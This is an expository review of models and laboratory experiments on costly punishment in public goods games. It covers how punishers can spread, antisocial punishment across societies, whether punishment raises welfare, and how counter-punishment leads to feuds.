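Boyd, Gintis and Bowles built a model to show how punishers could survive when rare. Groups of 18 stay together for an average of 25 rounds. At the start, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal a willingness to punish. Punishers then cooperate and punish defectors only if enough others have signalled. Otherwise, they defect like everybody else and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

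They also assume that the total cost of punishment falls as more individuals punish together. In their main calculations, four punishers each bear a sixteenth of the cost that a lone punisher would, so the total is a quarter as high.

Suppose punishment requires four punishers. In a group with exactly four, none of them can gain by dropping out, because punishment would stop and cooperation would end with it. If a group has more than four, a punisher could gain by dropping out, because the others would still punish. If it has fewer, the punishers' signal is wasted. Punishers therefore spread only if groups with exactly the required number are common enough. Cooperators who don't punish can still enter the population, but they replace defectors and leave the number of punishers about the same.

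Among unrelated players, rare punishers still fail because they seldom find enough partners. They succeed if group members are slightly related (a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups), contributions produce four times what the contributor gives up, and two to four punishers are required. If contributions produce only twice what the contributor gives up, punishers can persist once common but can't spread when rare. If punishing in larger numbers brings no savings, punishers have to be much more common before selection favours them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify the savings by arguing that a heavily outnumbered offender is unlikely to hurt any of the punishers. That argument is much weaker where offenders can strike back at one punisher later.

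### Opting out, institutions, neighbours and reputation

The option to stay out of the game can also help the first punishers. Suppose players who stay out, known as loners, earn 1 unit, members of an all-defecting group earn 0 and members of an all-cooperating group earn 2. Loners displace defectors because they earn more. Cooperators can then displace loners, and defectors displace cooperators, so the population cycles. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, showed that this cycle can allow punishers to become established. When punishers instead of plain cooperators displace loners, defectors can't easily take over. Without the option to stay out, punishers may eventually take over a population of defectors, but Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, note that this can take so long that there is no punishment or cooperation most of the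 time.

In pool punishment, players pay in advance into a fund that fines defectors. This makes second-order free riding worse in one respect, because contributors pay even when nobody defects, while individual punishers don't. If the fund fines only defectors, plain cooperators therefore always earn more than contributors. In Sigmund and colleagues' 2010 model, such funds produced only temporary cooperation. Plain cooperators replaced contributors, defectors replaced plain cooperators, and loners replaced defectors before contributors could return. To be stable, funds also had to fine cooperators who didn't contribute.

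Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* that when players interact only with neighbours, cooperators can form clusters whose inner members rarely meet a defector. This can also protect punishers, because they and the cooperators who do not punish may end up in separate areas, and only the punishers keep defectors out of theirs. In a well-mixed population, cooperators who do not punish benefit from the punishers' protection everywhere.

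Reputation gives players a private reason to punish if others can find out who punishes and defect only against those who don't, because punishers then receive more cooperation. This requires reliable information about past punishment and players opportunistic enough to act on it.

### When anyone can punish anyone

Most of these models allow players to punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed that restriction. Players could cooperate, defect or stay out as loners, and could punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners, which gave 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak computed how common each strategy was in the long run for 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs.

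| Punishment allowed | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only cooperators may punish, and only defectors | 87% |
| Anyone may punish anyone | 34% |

The cycle described above explains this result. When players can fine anyone, stronger fines mostly help whichever strategy is already established. Cooperators can stop defectors from taking over by fining them, but loners can do the same to cooperators, and defectors to loners. Players punished cooperators about as often as defectors. Everyone also earned less, because the fines reduced payoffs without raising cooperation. In the few cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall.

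Loners avoid the game, so it may seem odd that they would punish cooperators. García and Traulsen found in 2012 that cooperation recovers if loners can't punish, even though defectors still can. But when Rand and Nowak removed loners from their model by requiring everyone to play, selection never favoured cooperation over defection, and the most common players were defectors who punished cooperators.

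*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models players who can set up a fund to punish defectors, a fund to punish cooperators, both or neither. Allowing funds that punish cooperators lowers cooperation by about six percentage points if players can't see which funds exist. If they can see the funds and respond to them, funds that punish defectors prevail even when all 65 possible strategies compete.

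Most players in the resulting population are opportunists, who cooperate only if their group has a fund against defectors. In groups of five, a funder always gets the 2 units from full cooperation and pays 0.7 for the fund, leaving 1.3. An opportunist gets 2 if at least one of the other four is a funder, and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two do equally well when

2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

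which gives x ≈ 0.77. The remaining 23% are funders, and 73% of groups have at least one. Second-order free riders don't destroy the fund, because as funders become rarer, an opportunist is more likely to end up in a group without cooperation. A lone supporter of a fund against cooperators also can't gain ground, because the existing fund fines that player for defecting.

This answer is convincing for visible institutions that work as intended, but García and Traulsen leave out corruption and mistaken fines. For individual punishment, players would need an equally reliable signal before the game. Reputation could supply it. In Hilbe and Traulsen's 2012 model, reputation led to punishment of defectors without antisocial punishment or second-order free riding. Salahshour's *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) also reports that punishment of defectors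 can evolve without group selection, optional participation or similar mechanisms, if players treat the punishment fund as a second public good.

These replies deal with punishment of cooperators. Retaliation for earlier fines, which Rand and Nowak also set aside, is a separate threat. In the four-player example, a punisher who reforms a defector recovers the cost within one round. If the defector first retaliates with an equal fine, the punisher loses 20 tokens in total and needs three rounds to recover them. The advantage of plain cooperators over punishers also grows from 5 tokens per offence to 20, so a group benefit or reputation that was just enough to sustain punishment becomes insufficient. Retaliating may also benefit the defector if a record of it deters punishers.

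### How severe the fine should be

Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, compared strict and graduated fines in a model where players could contribute any amount from nothing to everything. Each player had a contribution threshold below which they punished others. Under strict punishment, anyone below the threshold received the full fine and anyone above it received none. Under graduated punishment, the fine fell gradually as the contribution rose. Each result was the average of 50 simulation runs of a million generations each.

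Graduated fines produced more cooperation than strict fines when players met at random, but less when they played with fixed neighbours on a grid. Fines that ignored the size of the contribution altogether failed in both settings. Fixed neighbours can adapt to each other's thresholds, so a player who demands slightly more soon gets it. When players with different thresholds meet at random, a strict punisher often pays the full cost of fining someone who will meet a different punisher next time. Graduated fines, unlike strict fines, also reward small improvements by players who remain below the threshold.

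The finding depends on unusual assumptions. Each unit spent on punishment took ten from the punished player, compared with three in many experiments. Low earners were also more likely to die and leave room for others, so harming a rival could be an advantage in itself. Shimao and Nakamaru excluded antisocial punishment from the simulations, and their mathematical analysis suggests that cooperation fails to evolve when players punish cooperators.

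Punishment can also be mild because it is rare. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, simulated six types of cooperator on a grid. Each type punished defectors at a different rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of cases. When the game multiplied contributions by 3.5, cooperators could not survive without punishment. At a fine of 0.42, only the types that punished in at least 80% of cases could beat defectors on their own. The 60% type survived alongside these frequent punishers because it declined slowly enough that they eliminated the defectors before it died out. The 40% type did not survive.

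When the multiplier was 4, cooperators could survive without any punishment. Large fines then harmed the frequent punishers when they faced defectors alone, because punishers in this model jointly pay as much as they take away. In such favourable conditions, mild punishers could be the only type left. Punishment is often cheaper in experiments, where harsh fines might do less damage to those who impose them.

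Severe punishment can hurt punishers more directly if they sometimes defect. Huhh (2018), in *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied funders who cooperate only in proportion to how many others in their group have paid into the fund. These funders can displace defectors if at least two appear at once, but harsh fines stop them from spreading because they pay the fines themselves whenever they defect.

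Players can adjust how severely they punish instead of keeping to one level. *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2012) simulates cooperators who raise their fines by one step whenever a defector takes over a nearby cooperator's place, and lower them by one step every second round in which defectors don't spread. Fines therefore become high at the borders with defectors and disappear elsewhere. In a comparison where punishing cost as much as the fine and the multiplier was 2.8, adaptive punishers eliminated the defectors, while punishers with a steady fine died out. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility, because the steady fine stayed at one step while adaptive fines could go higher.

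The cost of punishing also mattered. When it was half the fine, large enough steps led to full cooperation even at a multiplier of 1, so punishment sustained a norm of contributing that created no surplus. When it was twice the fine, cooperators needed a multiplier of about 3.74 to survive, the same as without punishment, but they could eliminate defectors at 3.99 instead of 5.49.

### A penalty that grows and fades

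A fine can also depend on the offender's record. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) adds a penalty to the prisoner's dilemma equal to λ times a player's defection count, and suggests letting the count fade so that occasional lapses aren't punished forever. Suppose defecting gains 1 unit, as in the game used for withdrawal, λ is 0.4, and the count includes the current offence. The table compares a permanent count with one that shrinks by 10% each round.

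| Offence | Fine with a permanent count | Fine with a fading count |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second in a row | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Third in a row | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Second, ten rounds after the first | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Eleventh, at one every hundred rounds | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The permanent and fading counts both make a third defection in a row unprofitable. If an agent defects by accident once in a hundred rounds, the permanent count raises the fine by 0.4 units each time, so the fine for the eleventh accident is 4.4 units and keeps rising after that. Under the fading count, the fine never rises much above 0.4 units.

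Fading also lets patient offenders profit by spacing out their defections. A player who defects every tenth round is fined about 0.61 each time and keeps 0.39, while the other player loses 3. Deterring this player would take a λ above about 0.65, and the longer offenders wait between defections, the closer the first fine must be to the full gain of 1 unit. If the count fades too fast, even constant defection stays profitable. When the count halves every round, for example, the fine on a constant defector never exceeds 0.8. For that fine to exceed the gain of 1 eventually, λ has to be larger than the share of the count that fades each round. The example also assumes that somebody keeps an accurate record and that players can impose the fine without reducing their own payoffs, so it leaves the problem of second-order free riding unsolved.

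### Learning within a lifetime

In most of these models, fines change the population mainly by making defectors less successful, and individual defectors may keep defecting until others replace them. Such models understate the benefit of punishing, since a person or program that responds to a fine can start contributing in the next round. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let punished players cooperate afterwards, but this response was fixed rather than learned. Krasnow and colleagues likewise let punished free riders contribute later, made punishment occasional instead of automatic, and placed players in several overlapping groups. Punishment and cooperation then evolved even in sizable groups, without group selection.

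Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, combined selection with learning. Their players changed how much they contributed and punished in response to their own successes and failures, and those who did badly died and were replaced. The population started with selfish players who never punished, but it developed a dislike of being worse off than others and came to punish at close to the level seen in three laboratory experiments. However, Hetzer and Sornette built in the rule that spending on punishment rises in proportion to how much less the other player contributed, and they ruled out punishment of cooperators. The simulation therefore shows how strong proportional punishment might become, but not whether learners would arrive at it on their own.

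Learning could also make punishment harder to sustain. Punishing immediately lowers a learner's own payoff, so the learner may stop before any offender has changed its behavior. Offenders may also learn to avoid detection or to retaliate against whoever punished them.

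## Laboratory experiments on whether punishment pays

Laboratory experiments let researchers see how people respond to fines and whether the response is worth the cost. In most of the experiments below, players never learned who had fined them and had no separate chance to punish back, so punishers ran little risk of retaliation. Most researchers agree that punishment usually makes people contribute more, but researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether it leaves groups better off, even under these favourable conditions.

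### An early loss and a later gain

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students each play ten rounds of the four-player game with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Forty stayed in the same group throughout, while the other 72 changed groups after every round. Severe punishment cost disproportionately more, with one punishment point costing 1 token, five costing 9 and ten costing 30. Against a free rider earning 44 tokens, a single point removed 4.4 tokens for each token spent, while ten points removed only about 1.5.

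In the fixed groups, players contributed an average of 7.5 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 17 with it. In the reshuffled groups, the averages were 3.7 and 11.5. The fixed groups also settled on contributing everything, which 82.5% of their players did in the last round with punishment. Contributions in the reshuffled groups varied widely, and no more than 14% of players chose any single amount.

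Players punished roughly in proportion to the offence, although the rules didn't require it. In the fixed groups, a player received about 0.4 more punishment points for each token they fell short of the others' average. Contributing more than the average had no systematic effect on punishment. Players who were fined after holding something back contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, where the improvement mostly benefited people other than the punisher, the figures were still 78% and 3.8 tokens. Fehr and Gächter confirmed in a 2002 experiment that people punish even when they know they will never meet the offender again, and called such punishment altruistic.

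The researchers suspected that players punished out of anger. In a questionnaire, 33 other people imagined meeting a group member who had contributed only 2 tokens. Their median anger was 6 on a seven-point scale if the other members had contributed 14 to 18 tokens, and 4 if they had contributed 3 to 7. Imagined anger is weak evidence of the actual players' motives, but it fits the proportional pattern of their fines.

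In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. They were earning more by the fourth round if their membership was fixed and by the ninth if it was reshuffled. In the last round, the fixed groups earned about 20% more and the reshuffled groups about 10% more. If nobody had paid to fine others or been fined in that round, the fixed groups' contributions would have put them about 40% ahead, so punishment was still using up roughly half of the benefit.

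### When players punish contributors

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on a fine removed three from the target. The table shows average contributions, out of a possible 20 tokens, for half of the cities.

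| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and had no statistically significant effect in the other five. In Muscat, Riyadh and Athens, players contributed no more with punishment than without it and also paid for the fines, so punishment must have lowered their earnings.

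The difference was closely related to antisocial punishment, which means fining people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Players in some cities fined almost nobody in this way, while players in others fined such people as harshly as free riders. The correlation between a city's average antisocial punishment and its average contribution was −0.90. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors also raised their contributions less after a fine, perhaps because contributing more gave them less protection from further fines.

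Herrmann and colleagues' broad measure of antisocial punishment includes fines between players who contributed the same amount, as well as cases where a player who contributed 2 tokens fined someone who contributed 3. Some of these punishers may have wanted everyone to contribute more.

Revenge is another possible motive. Players who received more punishment in one round tended to impose more antisocial punishment in the next, perhaps because they guessed that high contributors had fined them. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) questions this explanation. It found a statistically significant relationship in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment. It also reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Players in groups whose members never met again had little reason to seek revenge, yet they spent about as much on fining cooperators as players in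 fixed groups. The experiment had only five sessions with changing groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The paper's reanalysis of the 16 cities suggests a different motive. Few players fined only people who contributed more than they did. In Athens, 55% fined both people who contributed more than they did and people who contributed less, compared with 10% in Boston. These players may have been enforcing their own idea of a normal contribution, even if it was low. This fits the theoretical result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

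Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations based on groups of students, so they can't show that weak institutions cause people to punish cooperators.

### Why the highest earners did not punish

Punishment can also be a bad choice for the punisher even when it makes other people cooperate. Dreber and colleagues studied this with 104 participants, who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Some sessions offered only cooperation and defection, while others also let a player pay 1 unit to fine the partner 4. Unlike in the public goods experiments, the partner could respond to a fine in the next round. Cooperating gave the partner 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others.

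| Benefit to the other player | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of decisions to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Average payoffs did not change significantly because punishment, though fairly rare, was destructive enough to cancel most or all of the gain from extra cooperation. When the benefit was 2 units, each act of cooperation added 1 unit to the pair's total and each punishment destroyed 5. The extra cooperation added about 0.31 units per decision, while punishment destroyed about 0.38. When the benefit was 3 units, the extra cooperation added about 0.33 units per decision and punishment destroyed about 0.29.

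Players who punished more often earned less, and in the sessions with the smaller benefit the five highest earners never punished. High earners might have met more cooperative partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how players responded to defection. High earners tended to respond by defecting and low earners by punishing.

This comparison shows that punishing was costly for the individual, but not that everyone would have earned more without the option to punish. The high earners played in sessions where anyone could punish, and their partners may have cooperated partly because they feared punishment. If so, the high earners were second-order free riders, meaning they benefited from the threat of punishment while others paid to punish.

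### Longer games and lasting damage

In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, each token spent on punishment must raise later contributions by a total of about 6.7 tokens to pay for itself. Punishment in the last round can't do this, but a token spent earlier can pay for itself in seven rounds if it raises someone's contribution by one token a round.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested the effect of time by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. Earlier studies had often found lower earnings with punishment, but Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, cite the 2008 result as evidence that punishment no longer lowers earnings when the game is long enough. Groups then have time to recover their early losses and later benefit from cooperation with fewer fines.

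That reasoning assumes that a fine does no damage beyond the current round. Rockenbach and Wolff give the example of a hunter whom the others beat for not helping. He may be more willing to hunt the next day but less able to. They studied the problem with a dynamic public goods game, in which the outcome of one round determines what players can contribute in the next.

The 72 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Nine groups could punish and nine couldn't. Each player started with 20 tokens and began each later round with whatever they had at the end of the previous one, plus 2 tokens. If all four players contributed everything, their wealth grew by 60% a round, not counting the extra 2 tokens. A token destroyed in an early round could therefore cost the group more than ten tokens five rounds later. Small fines removed nearly three tokens for each token spent, but large fines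 were much less efficient, with 30 tokens costing 23.5 to remove.

Groups that could punish did not end up significantly or substantially richer than groups that could not. When players punished low contributions heavily in the first round, the targets often retaliated immediately and the group stayed relatively poor. Groups that never punished free riders also did badly. In the successful groups, players punished cautiously and those they punished did not retaliate. A group's contributions in the first round predicted its later success only when punishment was unavailable.

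Rockenbach and Wolff did not assign different levels of punishment severity to the groups, so their results do not show that mild punishment caused the success. Players may have punished mildly because they were in groups where people responded well. The payment rule also weakened the incentive to build up wealth, because doubling one's final wealth raised the payment by only about 22%.

### Fourteen features at once

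The older experiments differed in length, group size, the price of fines and much else, so it is hard to tell why their results differed. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game together. They recruited 7,100 people online, who made 147,618 decisions under 360 sets of rules. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026.

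Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. Each coin spent on punishment removed 1 to 4 coins from the target. The researchers also varied how much each contribution returned and whether players could use a chat window, reward one another, see one another's earnings, see who had fined them, or know when the game would end. Each game with punishment had a counterpart with the same rules but no punishment.

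The researchers collected their data in two waves. In the first, they tried 320 sets of rules, usually once each, to cover as many combinations as possible. In the second, they chose 20 new pairs at random and ran each version 8 to 12 times, which made the results for those games much more reliable.

The welfare scale runs from 0, where nobody contributes, to 1, where everybody contributes everything, both without fines or rewards. The extremes for the first wave in the table are averages over clusters of similar games, because the result from a single game would be too unreliable.

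| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
| Average welfare | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Largest gain in welfare | 0.56 → 0.80 (+43%) | 0.63 → 0.81 (+29%) |
| Largest loss in welfare | 0.78 → 0.44 (−44%) | 0.72 → 0.40 (−44%) |

If nobody used fines or rewards, average welfare would roughly equal the share of coins contributed. Contributions of 80% would give welfare of about 0.80, but the first-wave average was 0.63. Fines and the cost of imposing them therefore seem to have lowered welfare by about 0.17, more than twice what the extra contributions added. The average loss was smaller in the second wave and fell just short of statistical significance.

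The effect of punishment clearly depended on the rules, but the most extreme results probably exaggerate how much. The best and worst of 20 results are probably partly due to luck, and Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between results reflected real differences in the effect of punishment. The 29% gain is more reliable than the 43% gain because it comes from repeated runs of the same game.

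### Which features predicted welfare

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to fit a statistical model that included every feature and every pair of features. The model then predicted how well groups with punishment would do in the 20 new games from each game's rules and its result without punishment. To measure how much the predictions depended on a feature, they shuffled its values among the games and checked how much the error rose.

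| Feature | Rise in error after shuffling | Relation to welfare under punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Higher when players can talk |
| Where the coins start | 18% | Depends on whether players can contribute part of their coins |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can talk |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Higher when players can reward one another |
| Coins removed per coin spent | About 0% | No clear relation |

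Communication was more than three times as important as any other feature. It may help players agree on how much to contribute and whom to fine, and it may make retaliation less likely, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Some of the 60% may also reflect how much communication helps groups in general. The model allowed for this by including the result without punishment, but in the first wave that result usually came from a single game, which is an unreliable measure of how well groups do under those rules.

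Several other features were helpful in some games and harmful in others. When players could communicate, punishment was more beneficial in longer games, perhaps because groups that had agreed on a norm needed fewer fines later. The benefit was weaker when players could see one another's earnings. Players who see that free riders or non-punishers earn more may be less willing to enforce the norm, but again the researchers could not identify the cause.

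In some games, the coins started in the common pool instead of in private accounts, and players decided how many to withdraw. This leaves the possible payoffs unchanged. Starting in the pool made punishment more beneficial when players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial when they had to withdraw all or none. Making earnings visible reduced the benefit of punishment in the first case and increased its harm in the second. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this pattern.

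The researchers asked 53 social scientists, including six who had published on public goods games, and 500 laypeople to make the same 20 predictions. The model explained 53% of the variation, measured against a baseline of always guessing the first-wave average. The experts' average predictions explained only 2% and the laypeople's 5%, and none of the 553 people did better than the model. Twenty games is a small test, and the uncertainty range for the model's lead over the experts' average just includes zero. The model also had the advantage of hundreds of earlier results from the same kind of participants. Still, people who have studied these games seem to have little idea how the games' features combine.

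### Reconsidering the older disagreement

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how much groups cooperate without punishment. Without it, Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed about 37% of their tokens, compared with 73% in the first wave of the new study. Punishment raised contributions by about 48 percentage points in Fehr and Gächter's groups and by 7 in the first wave. Groups that already contribute most of their tokens can gain little from punishment, but each fine destroys as much of their earnings as it would in a less cooperative group. The high starting level in the new study is unsurprising because its games often let players talk or reward one another.

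The new results also qualify the argument that punishment pays in the long run. Alsobay and colleagues found that additional rounds helped only when players could communicate, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in long games without communication. But no game in the new study ran longer than 30 rounds, so a benefit could still appear later. The results do suggest that adding a few rounds to a game without communication is not enough to make punishment pay.

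The weak effect of the price of fines is more surprising, because researchers had given the price much attention. Dreber and colleagues chose a ratio of one to four because earlier work had found it more effective. Alsobay and colleagues warn that their model may have missed a real effect. The price also determines how much damage a player can do with a given amount of money, but players still decide how much to spend. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the severity of punishment is unimportant, or that proportional and flat fines work equally well.

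It is also unclear whether the model would work in other populations. Herrmann and colleagues kept the rules constant and found large differences between cities, while Alsobay and colleagues varied the rules but used similar online participants throughout. A rule that makes punishment useful among people who mainly fine free riders might help little where many people also fine contributors.

### What short games reveal about lasting norms

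Because researchers decide who can punish, these experiments provide good evidence that having the option to punish changes behaviour. Participants are anonymous and so cannot hope to gain a reputation, which helps to show that some people will pay to punish without any personal benefit. It is harder to tell whether the resulting cooperation amounts to a lasting norm.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions fell significantly as soon as the researchers removed the option to punish, even in fixed groups that had cooperated well for ten rounds. Those players evidently still depended on the threat of punishment. In Haifa, removing punishment lowered contributions in fixed groups only from 11.7 to 10.7 tokens, a difference that could be due to chance. Contributions in those groups had less room to fall because they were lower to begin with.

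People also bring norms with them. In the 16 cities, players who cooperated and either punished nobody or punished only free riders increased their contributions more in the first round with punishment, before anyone could have fined them, than in all later rounds combined. They must have expected others to punish free riding, and ten rounds in a laboratory can't explain that expectation.

The players in these games can't leave the group, teach the rule to a newcomer or run into someone the day after fining them. Researchers also dispute how much costly punishment occurs outside the laboratory. Abdullah Almaatouq, a researcher on the 14-feature study, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment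 in the setting where they plan to act.

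## Laboratory experiments in which the punished can strike back

Most of the experiments described so far protected punishers from revenge. Other researchers added one or more stages to each round in which punished players could punish back. Enough players took revenge to discourage others from fining free riders, and some groups fell into feuds that destroyed more than cooperation had produced.

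### Fining someone who can fine back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to the standard four-player game, in which only players who had been fined could act, by fining the people who had fined them. In the sessions where groups changed after every round, players imposed 136 fines out of a possible 1,080, and the targets retaliated for about a quarter of them. Of these retaliatory fines, 55% were as large as the original fine and 13% were larger.

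One reply for every four fines makes punishing considerably more expensive. In the example used earlier, the smallest fine that deters a free rider costs the punisher 5 tokens and takes 15 from the free rider. If one such fine in four draws an equal fine in return, the punisher loses another 3.75 tokens on average, which raises the expected cost from 5 to 8.75 tokens.

Punishment raised contributions much less under these conditions. Average contributions rose from 4.0 tokens without fines to 6.8 with them in one session, and from 3.2 to 5.8 in another. In a third, where four people never contributed, the average fell from 3.6 to 2.5. The average gain was about 1.4 tokens, compared with 3.5 in a control session where nobody could fine back. (The overall averages printed in the paper imply a gain of only 0.2 tokens, but they don't match its session figures.) The published article, *Punishment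 and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concluded that cooperation broke down because cooperators became less willing to fine free riders. Groups also earned less than they did without punishment.

### Revenge and the fining of people who don't punish

A second chance to fine could also help cooperation, because players can use it against people who failed to fine free riders. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated this use from revenge by varying what players learned after the first fines. Their 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each version. Players' identifying labels changed every round, so nobody could single out a player for revenge over an earlier round.

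| What players learned after the first fines | What they could respond to | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No second chance to fine | – | 15.5 |
| Who had fined the others, but not who had fined them | Failure to punish | 16.2 |
| Only who had fined them | Being fined | 7.2 |
| Everything | Both | 10.6 |
| Everything, with five punishment stages | Both, repeatedly | 9.9 |

Allowing revenge lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players couldn't identify people who failed to punish, and by 5.6 when they could. Letting players fine non-punishers raised contributions by 0.7 or 3.4 tokens, depending on whether revenge was possible, but neither increase was statistically significant. Contributions also varied a lot between groups. When players could only take revenge, one group averaged 16 tokens and another averaged 2.

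Revenge seems to have worked by discouraging the most active punishers. When players knew only who had fined them, those who had punished more than average assigned about half a point less in the next round for each point they received in return. Players fined for punishing too little assigned more in the next round, but only by roughly a tenth of a point for each point received. Some revenge continued even when the punishers' names were hidden, because players tended to fine whoever had punished other people heavily, presumably guessing that the same person had fined them.

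With five punishment stages, fines reduced players' earnings from the contribution stage by an average of 41%, not counting what they spent on fining others. Players contributed about half of their tokens but ended up with less than the 20 tokens a round they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Losses added up quickly in one exchange between player A, who had contributed 12 tokens, and player D, who had contributed none. A assigned D 5 punishment points, D returned 1, A assigned 3 more, D returned 2, and A assigned a final 2. Points had the same costs and effects as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Even if nobody else punished either player, A's earnings for the round fell from 20.8 tokens to slightly below zero, mostly because of what A spent on punishing, and D's fell from 32.8 tokens to −3. D always assigned fewer points than it had just received, but A responded to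 a single point with three.

### Avoiding feuds by tolerating free riders

Players who foresee such exchanges can avoid them by not punishing. In Nikiforakis and Engelmann's *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (2011), players determined how long each round lasted, because a new punishment stage followed whenever somebody had imposed a fine. Feuds were rare because players chose strategies that prevented them. When players could also carry a feud over into later rounds, they punished free riders much less, and cooperation and earnings fell increasingly behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge. Feuds can therefore be rare because people have stopped enforcing the norm.

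That experiment lasted only ten rounds. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a similar one that lasted 30. The researchers assigned 120 students to fixed groups, with ten groups in each of three versions. In the first version, nobody could punish. In the second, players could fine one another anonymously once a round. In the third, players could continue punishing for as many stages as they wanted, and everyone kept the same identifying number throughout.

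| Version | Average contribution | Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 | Punishment points, rounds 1–15 → 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 22.7 | – |
| One anonymous stage | 13.5 | 27.7 | 0.96 → 0.29 |
| Open-ended, with fixed identities | 12.6 | 24.3 | 1.05 → 0.80 |

Contributions were nearly as high when players could take revenge as when they couldn't. But anonymous punishment became less frequent as cooperation became established, while punishment in the open-ended version remained common. Earnings in that version were not significantly higher than without punishment, even in the last rounds. Feuds in two of the ten groups accounted for most of the continued punishment, so the average is a poor description of a typical group. Still, the long-run gain seen under anonymous punishment is not guaranteed when a few groups can continue feuding.

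### Feuds among 96 players

The most detailed evidence on how feuds begin comes from *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012), a German and Austrian experiment. In it, 96 students played three public goods games, each with a new group of four. Every player started with €20 and in each game either contributed €1 or kept it. Contributions brought the same returns as in the standard game, so a free rider gained €0.60. Five punishment stages followed. In each, a player could spend up to €1 on fining each of the others, and every euro spent took €3 from the target. Players could see who had fined whom but did not know in advance how many stages there would be.

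In the first stage, players mostly fined people who hadn't contributed. After that, players' fines depended strongly on what the target had just done to them, and by the fourth stage the fines no longer clearly depended on whether the target had contributed. Of the players who fined anybody, 80% retaliated in the first game, 58% in the second and 42% in the third. Retaliation may have declined because players learned how expensive it was, or because they had less to retaliate against as cooperation rose.

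Larger fines drew larger counter-fines. Each extra 10 cents that a punisher spent raised the expected counter-fine by about 16% to 26%, so a punisher who spent ten times as much could expect a counter-fine four to eight times as large. Fehl and colleagues describe this as an eye for an eye, but their estimates imply that a typical player's average counter-fine, counting cases with none, was smaller than the original fine. By the feud arithmetic set out earlier, counter-fines of that size should shrink over time, though individual pairs could still do much worse than the average. Players chose the size of their fines, so heavy punishers may have provoked people in other ways.

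Fehl and colleagues counted a feud whenever one player fined another, the target fined them back, and the first player then fined the target again. They found 71 feuds, about one per group per game. The average feud lasted almost four of the five stages, and 46% ended only because there were no stages left.

How a feud started depended a good deal on who had imposed the first fine.

| First-stage fine | Number | Share that led to a feud |
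|---|---|---|
| A contributor fined a free rider | 106 | 23% |
| A free rider fined a contributor | 26 | about half |
| Both had contributed, or neither had | 42 | about half |

This is good evidence that people accept some punishment as deserved, much as contrite players do in theory. But justified fines were so common that they still started about 24 feuds, compared with about 34 for all other fines. So fining only free riders lowers the risk of a feud but doesn't remove it.

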